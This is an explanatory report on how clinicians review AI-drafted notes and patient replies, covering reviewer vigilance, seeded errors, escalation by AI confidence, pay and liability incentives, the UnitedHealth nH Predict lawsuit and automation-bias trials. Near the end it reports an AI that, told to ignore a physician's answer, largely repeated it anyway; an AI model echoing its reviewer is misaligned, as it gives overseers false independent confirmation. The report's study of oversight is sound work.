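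Making targets feel less rare did help. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls. They scattered extra displays with a known T through the task and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the ordinary, rare Ts. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the extra displays. Seeded errors might therefore keep reviewers alert as well as measure their detection rate, if the errors resemble the AI's real mistakes.

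Reviewers may find errors in AI drafts hard to catch because each kind of error is rare. A 3% error rate might include wrong doses, missed symptoms, outdated allergies and advice meant for another patient, each far rarer than 3%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that game players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. The players were searching pictures. Reading a draft against a chart is a different task, and the size of the effect there is unknown, but a reviewer who has not seen a wrong dose for a month is in much the same position as someone searching pictures for a rare item.

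### What the edits show

Reviewers' corrections to a draft leave a record, but the amount of editing is an imperfect measure of care. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, in which 31 physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 visit notes. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the AI had written them. The scribe's vendor calculated these figures and could supply them note by note for only 960 notes.

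The physician at 1.9% may have approved notes without checking them carefully, or may have had good drafts. Physicians in the pilot also rated 356 of their notes for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them, so even a careful reviewer would have had nothing to correct in those notes. In 19 notes (5.3%), physicians found a mistake that risked serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan or an incorrect statement that the patient had diabetes. Correcting such a mistake can change very little of the text, since changing one dose in a 500-word note changes 0.2% of the words.

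Heavy editing doesn't prove that a review was good either. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as family doctors, yet they gave all 26 notes they rated a perfect score. Perhaps they just had firm ideas about how a note should read. A lot of editing seems to have little to do with errors, though the sample is small (the vendor had editing figures for 21 of these specialists' notes).

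Editing rates may be more useful when tracked over time. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching the shares of notes that physicians leave untouched or edit heavily, since a change could be an early sign that vigilance is slipping. In the clinic group, a better model would presumably reduce everyone's editing at about the same time. If one reviewer's share of untouched drafts jumps while the other reviewers' shares stay level, someone should read a sample of that reviewer's drafts.

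Replies to patients get much more editing than notes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including a pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. The rate may be so low because a reply needs a fresh decision about what to tell the patient, while a note mostly records a conversation that the physician has just had.

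### Where the time goes

So far, AI drafts seem to save little writing time that an organisation could use for review instead. In the San Diego pilot, physicians with access to drafts read for longer, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. Hu and colleagues also describe a pilot with 162 clinicians in which reading and writing times did not change, although the clinicians used a fifth of the drafts and reported feeling less burdened.

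A study of visit notes found a similar result. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, followed 14 emergency departments that introduced an ambient scribe. Clinicians could choose when to use it, so the researchers could compare AI-drafted and conventional notes by the same 164 clinicians. The clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in an AI-drafted note. But the median active editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI notes and 18.4 minutes for conventional ones, and the median difference between the same clinician's AI and conventional notes was ten seconds, well within what chance could produce.

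That could improve patient safety if clinicians used the time they saved on typing to check what the AI had written, but the measure can't show whether they did. It excludes any stretch of more than 60 seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, even if the clinician is carefully reading a long note. Kashiouris and colleagues also did not assess whether the finished notes were accurate.

A bad draft can take more time to fix than it saves. In the Dartmouth study of patients' messages, one draft reply to a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea suggested that her acid reflux drug might require a change of diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* that someone who has to edit 75% of a draft might do better to start from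 scratch. He guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when physicians edit less than 30%. These are a clinician's estimates, because the researchers have measured editing but not yet time.

The clinic group would therefore be unwise to assume that the tool will save enough time to cover the review of its output. The group has to set aside separate time for review, regardless of its productivity targets.

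### Dividing 400 minutes among 1,000 drafts

Assume that the clinic group's reviewers catch 80% of wrong drafts when they take 60 seconds and 40% when they take 24. The studies above make a drop plausible, but none of them supplies these two numbers. With 30 wrong drafts a day, the basic formula needs one more term, for the share of the errors that are among the drafts someone reviews:

errors that get through = all errors × (1 − detection rate × share of errors in the reviewed drafts)

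If the reviewers rush through all 1,000, they catch only 40% of the 30 errors and miss 18. If they review 400 properly, they catch 80% of the errors in those, but the other 600 go out unread, so the result depends on which 400 they pick. Suppose those 400 contain 24 of the 30 errors. The reviewers miss an average of 4.8, and the other six go out unread, for a total of 10.8. If they pick the 400 at random, they see an average of 12 errors and miss 2.4 of them, and the other 18 go out unread, for a total of 20.4.

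| Policy | Reviewer-minutes a day | Wrong AI drafts sent a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rush all 1,000 (24 seconds each) | 400 | 18 |
| Review 400 properly, containing 80% of the errors | 400 | 10.8 |
| Review 400 properly, picked at random | 400 | 20.4 |
| Review all 1,000 properly | 1,000 | 6 |
| Produce only 400 drafts and review them all properly | 400 | 2.4 |

Random selection does worse than rushing because, on these assumptions, the detection rate rises fastest in the early seconds of a review. The first 24 seconds raise it from zero to 40%, and the next 36 raise it to 80%. In 400 minutes, a reviewer finds 12 errors by rushing and 9.6 by carefully checking randomly selected drafts.

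The two policies perform equally well when the chosen 400 drafts contain half of the errors. This means an error rate of 3.75% in the chosen drafts and 2.5% in the rest, so a selection method only slightly better than chance would match rushing.

The break-even share is the hurried detection rate divided by the careful one, so it changes with the assumed rates. If hurried reviewers caught 60% of errors, selection would have to capture 75% of the errors to be worthwhile. If they caught less than 32%, even careful review of a random selection would catch more errors than rushing. An organisation that has never measured its detection rate at different speeds can't tell which situation it is in.

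If reviewers are rushing, another 600 reviewer-minutes a day would stop 12 more errors, or one for every 50 minutes. If they already choose well what to check, the same extra time would stop fewer than five, or one for about every two hours. Two hours may still be worth spending if the error is a wrong dose of a blood thinner.

Producing fewer drafts has the lowest number in the table, but that number leaves out the other 600 replies, which staff would have to spend time writing themselves and which would also contain some errors. Even so, it is the only 400-minute policy in which someone properly reads every AI draft that goes out. The committee's approval ruled out sending any reply without review, so the group could not adopt selective review without going back to the committee. The approval also required reviewers to catch 90% of seeded errors before each increase in volume. Reviewers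 who catch 80% at their best would not have met that requirement, so the expansion would have stopped long before 1,000.

### Choosing what to review

Selective review requires predicting which drafts are likely to be wrong before anyone reads them. One approach uses what the organisation already knows about the task. Dakwa, Marshall and Chaffee sorted medication orders by complexity, based on how much the orders varied, whether the drug was on a list of high-alert medicines, and a survey of pharmacists. They then timed pharmacists' reviews and estimated how much time a hospital would save if the simplest orders skipped pharmacist review. A clinic could sort messages similarly, sending a reviewer any draft that mentions a new symptom or a change of medicine.

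Another approach is to ask the AI how confident it is and send the doubtful cases to a person, which engineers call *escalation*. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly from the company Scale AI, tested this in *READY or Not* on 750 questions about past patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two of the 16 AI systems were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to show that the AI and its human reviewers together met a target of 76%, one system needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other only 29.6%.

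This is probably because the second system's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. An accuracy score doesn't measure this, so a committee that plans to use escalation should test how well the system selects answers for review, as well as the drafts. The 76% target was modest, since it still leaves nearly a quarter of the answers wrong. A hospital that wanted 95% would probably need far more review, and Chatrath and colleagues allow for the possibility that no policy reaches the target.

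The selection of drafts for review should also take account of how much harm an error could do. In the clinic group, the six errors that go out unread in the good case might be six wrong opening hours or six false reassurances about chest pain. If confident-sounding drafts about serious symptoms are the hardest to flag, a selection that captures 80% of the errors could still miss most of the harm. A rule that sends every draft on certain topics to a reviewer protects against this better than a confidence score does.

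Reviewers who see only the selected drafts can't notice when the selection stops working, so someone has to spot-check the rest. Suppose a clinician in the group reads 20 of the 600 unreviewed drafts each day, after they have gone out, spending a minute on each. That makes 400 drafts in a month of 20 working days. The clinician will find about three errors if the selection works as planned and 1% of the drafts are wrong, or about ten if it has become no better than chance and 3% are wrong, so a month is usually enough to tell which is the case.

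By then, however, about 360 wrong replies would have gone out from that group instead of the planned 120. Spot checks find patterns, but they come too late for patients who received wrong replies, unless the clinician happens to pick those replies and can still call the patients. Spot checks suit errors that someone can correct later, such as a wrong billing code, much better than advice a patient may follow the same evening.

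### Price's case for testing without the clinician

The legal scholar Price thinks oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review, he argues that most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate medical AI, and that they often miss flawed or biased models even with tools designed to explain the output. He wants the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI to evaluate how well systems work with minimal help from clinicians, as they might be used where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would audit random samples once a system is in use. Until that is possible, he would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined checking duties, with training and support.

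The clinic example shows why this is attractive. A regulator who assumes careful review of every draft will expect six wrong replies a day, but patients of a clinic that rushes its reviews will get 18. A test of the AI alone gives 30, however busy the reviewers are. Price also sees a benefit for patients in poor or remote places, where a system that is safe only under expert supervision is of little use.

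Current error rates are the most obvious objection to dropping clinician review. Taylor and colleagues called careful review imperative because 5.3% of the rated notes in the Davis pilot contained serious mistakes. In one study that Hu and colleagues include, an older model, GPT-4, drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts risked severe harm or death. Newer models may well do better, but Burdick, who works on such tools and wants them to succeed, told Dartmouth that he can't foresee replies going out without a clinician editing them first.

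Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's equipment and surroundings instead of signs of disease. A central test could pass such a system just as easily without clinicians as with them. Hospitals would still have to test it locally, and Price says that many small or underfunded hospitals lack the staff for that.

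These objections count much more against letting AI reply unattended than against testing it that way. The clinic group has in effect already run such a test, when two clinicians checked 400 raw drafts and found serious errors in 12. An unattended system would have to cut that 3% error rate to 0.6% to match careful review of every draft, or to 1.8% to match rushed review. If the vendor's new model really has an error rate of 1.5%, it would send 15 wrong replies a day without review, three fewer than the old model sends when ten people rush through reviewing every draft.

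## What pay, targets and liability reward

The clinic group's reviewers rush because they have 24 seconds per draft, but more time would not be enough if they had good reasons to spend it on something else. Accepting a draft takes no further work, but a reviewer who rejects one has to write a reply, perhaps explain the decision, and fall further behind, mostly for the benefit of a patient who will never know the draft was wrong. Pay, managers' targets and malpractice law can all reduce or worsen this imbalance.

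### The payoff from one doubtful draft

A reviewer who has read a draft and thinks it may be wrong can accept it in no more time. Rejecting it takes four minutes, three to write a new reply and one to record a reason. If the reviewer accepts a wrong draft, there is a 1% chance that it leads to a complaint or lawsuit that takes ten hours to deal with, an average of six minutes per wrong draft accepted. These figures are assumptions, and the table counts only the reviewer's own time.

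| Reviewer's choice | Cost if the draft is right | Cost if the draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 minutes | 6 minutes on average |
| Reject and rewrite | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |

Rejection saves the reviewer time only if the draft is more likely to be wrong than a certain threshold:

threshold = cost of rejecting ÷ average cost of accepting a wrong draft

Here the threshold is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, so a purely self-interested reviewer would send some drafts that were more likely wrong than right. If rejection took one minute, the threshold would fall to 17%. If it took more than six minutes, the reviewer would lose by rejecting even a draft they knew to be wrong.

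Reviewers who are paid per draft earn less when they reject a draft and have to replace it. Replacing one takes four minutes, during which a colleague who accepts a draft every 24 seconds is paid for ten. Targets for drafts per hour also discourage rejection. A minimum rejection rate would encourage it, but reviewers could meet the minimum by rewriting harmless sentences.

Few clinicians are this selfish. If the reviewer minds harm to the patient as much as losing an hour of their own time, accepting a wrong draft is as bad for them as losing 66 minutes, and the threshold drops to 6%. Concern for the patient is therefore the reviewer's main reason to avoid accepting a wrong draft in this example, and it also has to motivate the reading. In the clinic group, 36 more seconds of reading raised the detection rate from 40% to 80%, which catches an error in another 1.2% of drafts. After subtracting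 the time spent rewriting, that is worth about one second per draft to the selfish reviewer and 45 seconds to the conscientious one. If a better model halves the error rate, the conscientious reviewer's benefit falls to 22 seconds, less than the extra reading time, although each remaining error is as dangerous to the patient as before.

The organisation controls several of these numbers. It can pay for review by the hour, count a rejected draft as finished work, or let a reviewer hand a bad draft to a colleague. Making acceptance a minute slower would lower the threshold as much as making rejection a minute faster, but it would also add a minute to the review of each of the 970 good drafts a day.

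### Does being answerable improve checking?

A sign-off is supposed to make reviewers more careful by making them answerable for the output. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), with students who performed a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. The effect of a sign-off may therefore depend on what clinicians have to answer for, since they can be accountable for accuracy in principle but judged on speed in daily practice.

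A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

Making professional pilots accountable, by contrast, did not significantly change their performance in *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Those who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the results. These pilots may have been more careful anyway.

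Clinicians who sign all day probably resemble the pilots more than the students. They could already lose their licence and they care about their patients, so another reminder that they are responsible may add little. The students also had a short task and knew they would have to answer for it, whereas a clinician may sign thousands of outputs before anyone asks about one. A weekly conversation about a few recent decisions would be closer to the conditions that worked in the laboratory. The experiments did not measure how long the effect would last, or whether it would hold for a clinician with 100 drafts to review.

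However, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that using AI weakens people's sense of responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. If so, that sense of responsibility, which seemed to protect some pilots, may fade in the clinicians who use AI most.

### How jurors judge disagreement with AI

In the payoff table, rejection is legally safe, but a reviewer who rejects a correct output can harm a patient. In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. American juries often decide whether the doctor breached that duty, so researchers have asked ordinary people to judge invented cases.

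Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, led an experiment with more than 1,300 people acting as jurors. They read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of the cases, which differed in whether the radiologist had AI, what the AI found, and whether jurors learned its error rate.

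In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team then tested a change in the radiologist's working method with 282 participants. In the case they considered, the AI correctly flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist dismissed it. Half learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's finding available. The others learned that the radiologist had read it twice, first without AI and then with it. The table combines the brain-bleed results from both experiments.

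| What jurors learned | Experiment | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist worked without AI | First | 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | First | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often its negative results were wrong | First | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | First | Nearly 75% |
| AI found it; radiologist read the scan once | Second | 74.7% |
| AI found it; radiologist read the scan twice | Second | 52.9% |

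The radiologist missed the same bleed in every row, and the verdict depended mostly on whether the AI had found it. The gap between 56% and 50% could be chance, so there is little evidence that a radiologist is protected when the AI makes the same mistake, unless jurors hear how often the AI makes it. There is much clearer evidence that jurors penalize radiologists for overruling a correct AI.

A radiologist who knows about this penalty has a reason to accept the AI's positive findings, including doubtful ones. If an AI flags 100 scans and 20 show a real bleed, the radiologist should dismiss the other 80. Those correct dismissals are unlikely to lead to lawsuits, so juries will see only cases where the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. Patients who have unnecessary tests because a radiologist was afraid to disagree with the AI are much less visible.

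The double reading reduced the penalty even though the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. Jurors may have thought the radiologist was more careful, or had a stronger reason to disagree with the AI. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a second look from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026) adds that it is unknown whether double reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. A hospital would have to pay for the extra reading time, and a first reading done only for the record could become a formality, as any other sign-off can. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such findings to weigh costs and benefits when choosing a workflow.

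In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults, standing in for jurors, about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient after an AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care. Respondents preferred doctors to accept standard advice and were about equally tolerant of accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. This contrasts with earlier suggestions by legal scholars, including Price, that malpractice law might discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

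Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the hypothetical case, a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed by a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 (least reasonable) to 7 (most reasonable).

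American adults rated the reasonableness of a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give a standard dose at 5.45 on average, and that of a doctor who rejected it at 4.74. Part of that gap may reflect the treatment, because the doctor who rejected the advice also gave a nonstandard dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. A doctor who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the scores were 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it. The Americans therefore judged either treatment more reasonable when the doctor agreed with the AI. German physicians also judged the nonstandard dose more favourably when the AI had recommended it, but German laypeople did not.

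Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent in all three groups. That conclusion is weaker for the German physicians, because their smaller sample is too small to rule out a difference of about 0.7 points, nearly as large as the effect of rejecting standard advice. The researchers also excluded almost half of the American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

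A real jury hears experts, deliberates and sees more than a page of text, so these percentages don't predict how often a doctor will lose in court. Attitudes may also change as people become familiar with AI. But doctors can act on a fear of lawsuits long before enough verdicts exist to show whether it is justified. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress.

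### Blame without control

Jurors might be judging the wrong party even if they judge every decision fairly. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a clinic that buys an accurate, fast AI system and turns its physicians into "controllers" of the output. Because checking should take less time than a full assessment, the clinic gives each physician more patients. The physicians then have too little time to question the AI, so they approve nearly everything. When a patient is harmed, the clinic and the manufacturer can blame the physician who was formally in charge.

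Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term *liability sponge* for a person in this position, who absorbs blame for a machine's mistakes. They worry that a physician's share of the liability may exceed their share of the control, even if a court divides the liability among several parties. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Giorgetti and colleagues note that it gives little detail on how to make that oversight effective. A clinic could comply on paper by adding a person mainly to bear responsibility.

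The mismatch can be large. When the clinic group's reviewers rush, they let through 18 wrong replies each day. They would catch 12 of those if they had time to read properly, but all 18 carry a reviewer's name.

There are still good reasons to keep clinicians responsible. A clinician can learn things from the patient that the AI was never given, and can adapt a recommendation to the patient's wishes. An injured patient needs to be able to hold someone accountable, which is difficult if the hospital, the vendor and the model's developer all blame each other. Releasing the clinician from liability would also remove one of the few personal consequences of accepting a wrong output. Under the payoffs in the table, a reviewer with no conscience and no fear of complaints would never reject anything.

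*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of health care AI liable. Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

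These positions are compatible if people are held responsible for what they control. A reviewer who had five minutes, the full chart and a clear warning should answer for ignoring the warning. If the reviewer had 24 seconds, the people who set the schedule should answer for much of the result. Giorgetti and colleagues say it is still unclear how courts should measure and weigh such contributions. Until courts settle that, an organisation can at least record how much time and information its reviewers had, which would make it harder to blame them for conditions they did not choose.

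### Staff targets at UnitedHealth

A manager's target can be a more immediate pressure than the risk of a lawsuit. The clearest allegation of such pressure concerns UnitedHealth, which sells private plans under Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

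Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which alleges that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of medical judgement to deny coverage.

According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projected length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a patient with a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across 50 such patients, the total allowance would be ten days,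 and one patient who needed two extra weeks would exceed it. Under either reading, an employee who disagreed with the algorithm would have had to worry about their own job as well as the patient's recovery.

A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, told Becker's that the company does not use the tool to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). That could be true in the sense that a person makes every final decision. But if that person's performance evaluation depends on matching the algorithm, the algorithm can still strongly influence their decisions.

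The lawsuit's best-known number, the "90% error rate", is the share of appealed denials that the company reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that means about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. Still, when so few patients appeal, wrong denials cost the insurer very little.

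The court has not decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. The judge dismissed several state-law claims but let two contract claims proceed, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. In September 2025, the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The records must go back to November 2017, before the company began using the nH Predict algorithm, so the plaintiffs can look for changes. The judge also ordered the company to produce documents from its internal AI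 review board, but refused the plaintiffs' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

The judge cited a Senate report finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted both together, it is impossible to tell from the increase alone how much was due to the software, the staff or their targets. The pay and disciplinary records may help separate these explanations.

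UnitedHealth has since sought to add the filed-rate defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026), which generally limits lawsuits that would have a court second-guess rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that the company had raised it more than a year too late. The magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence on 1 September 2026, and the *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

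### Paying the reviewer's employer

A payment scheme can create a similar incentive without setting a target for individual staff. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely required approval before treatment. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, it had fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare's private plans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, designed the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model to extend these reviews to selected services, including skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, in six states from January 2026.

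Under the agency's design, technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. The agency pays them a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for quality. Only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules.

This makes refusal slower than approval, the opposite of the usual incentive in reviewing AI drafts. But the money may outweigh the time. If a treatment cost $10,000 and the company's share were 10%, a lasting refusal would earn it $1,000. Twenty minutes of a clinician's time at $150 an hour would cost $50. These figures are illustrative, but they show why requiring human review cannot by itself offset the financial incentive to refuse. The clinician's independence matters more, including whether the employer tracks how often each clinician refuses. The quality adjustment could also help if it deducts more for a wrong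 refusal than the refusal earns.

Cigna faces a lawsuit over a process called PxDx, in which its doctors allegedly denied claims in batches. WISeR raises a different concern, that a clinician who does read each request may still be under pressure not to go against the company's financial interest.

### Rewarding careful use

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used incentives to get clinicians to attend to its AI tool, AI Consult. The clinician makes the decisions and the AI checks them, which reverses the usual arrangement. The tool shows green when it finds no concern, yellow for a lesser concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must look at a red warning but may overrule it.

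Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics in 2025. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study did not show a significant improvement in patients' recovery.

Installing the software was not enough, so Penda also used coaching, support from colleagues, individual measurement and incentives to encourage clinicians to respond to the warnings. One measure was the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place, which fell among clinicians who had the tool. Because Penda introduced these changes together, the study cannot show how much the incentives contributed.

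The score also improves whenever a clinician clears a red warning, whether by correcting a real mistake or by giving in to a bad suggestion. The independent ratings suggest that clinicians at Penda mostly made useful changes, but another clinic that copied the score without the ratings could reward clinicians for obeying the AI. To reward careful use, it would have to give clinicians as much credit for overruling a wrong warning as for acting on a right one.

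## How to lay out the review of a single output

A wrong draft can mislead even a reviewer who has enough time, and the review screen affects how often that happens. Its designers decide whether reviewers form an opinion before seeing the draft, what evidence appears beside it, how the software marks doubtful passages, what reviewers can do besides approve, and when a second person must review the draft.

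Clinicians do not always use good advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Reviewers of AI drafts also have to resist bad advice, which several experiments have tested directly.

### How far a wrong suggestion pulls

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, presented as an AI's. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists'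 accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably encouraged trust, and a hospital would not knowingly buy an AI that is wrong on anywhere near 30% of images. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence radiologists rather than how often it does harm.

Written advice has a similar effect. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and were free to consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points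 after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. The group given flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who receives a mistaken laboratory report or a colleague's wrong opinion will also do worse. The trial cannot rule this out because it compared only wrong and right advice from an AI. To isolate automation bias, researchers would also need a group that received the same wrong advice from a person. A group with no advice would show how much of the gap came from losing useful help.

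In a small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they worked alone. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. So a wrong suggestion can leave inexperienced readers worse off than no suggestion, though a wrong mark from a colleague might have misled them just as much.

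Patients are harmed either way, but the remedy depends on the explanation. Warnings about AI might help if reviewers trust machines too much, but reviewers who are reacting normally to bad information need better ways to check it. The physicians in the 2025 trial had already received such warnings during 20 hours of training, which is a reason to put more effort into helping reviewers check the information.

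### Whether the reviewer judges first

Mock jurors were less harsh on a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's finding, but this doesn't show that reading first catches more errors. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the diagnoses of a specially instructed version of GPT-4 first. The other 43 first submitted their own answers to the AI, then decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

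In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's. The 43 who answered first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's answer. The three-point difference could easily be chance, because the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient's care, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. They also took about a minute less per case (631 seconds compared with 688), though this too could be chance.

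These results seem to favour showing the AI's answer first, but that may be because the AI alone scored 87%, so anything that moved physicians closer to its answers would tend to raise their scores. Reviewers are there to catch the AI's errors, and the trial included no planted errors to test which order helps them do that. Some evidence favours having reviewers judge the case first. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation written by a language model.

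Judging first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's output. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%. Without the first answers, nobody could have counted the cases where scores fell. An organisation that shows the AI's draft immediately can't tell whether a reviewer who accepted it actually agreed with it.

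The reviewer's opinion can also influence the AI. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the same conversation as the case, and the AI had instructions to ignore them while it made its own assessment. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the AI repeats the reviewer's opinion, the reviewer can mistake this for independent confirmation. For drafted replies, the software can easily prevent this by writing the draft before the reviewer opens the message and hiding it until the reviewer has decided.

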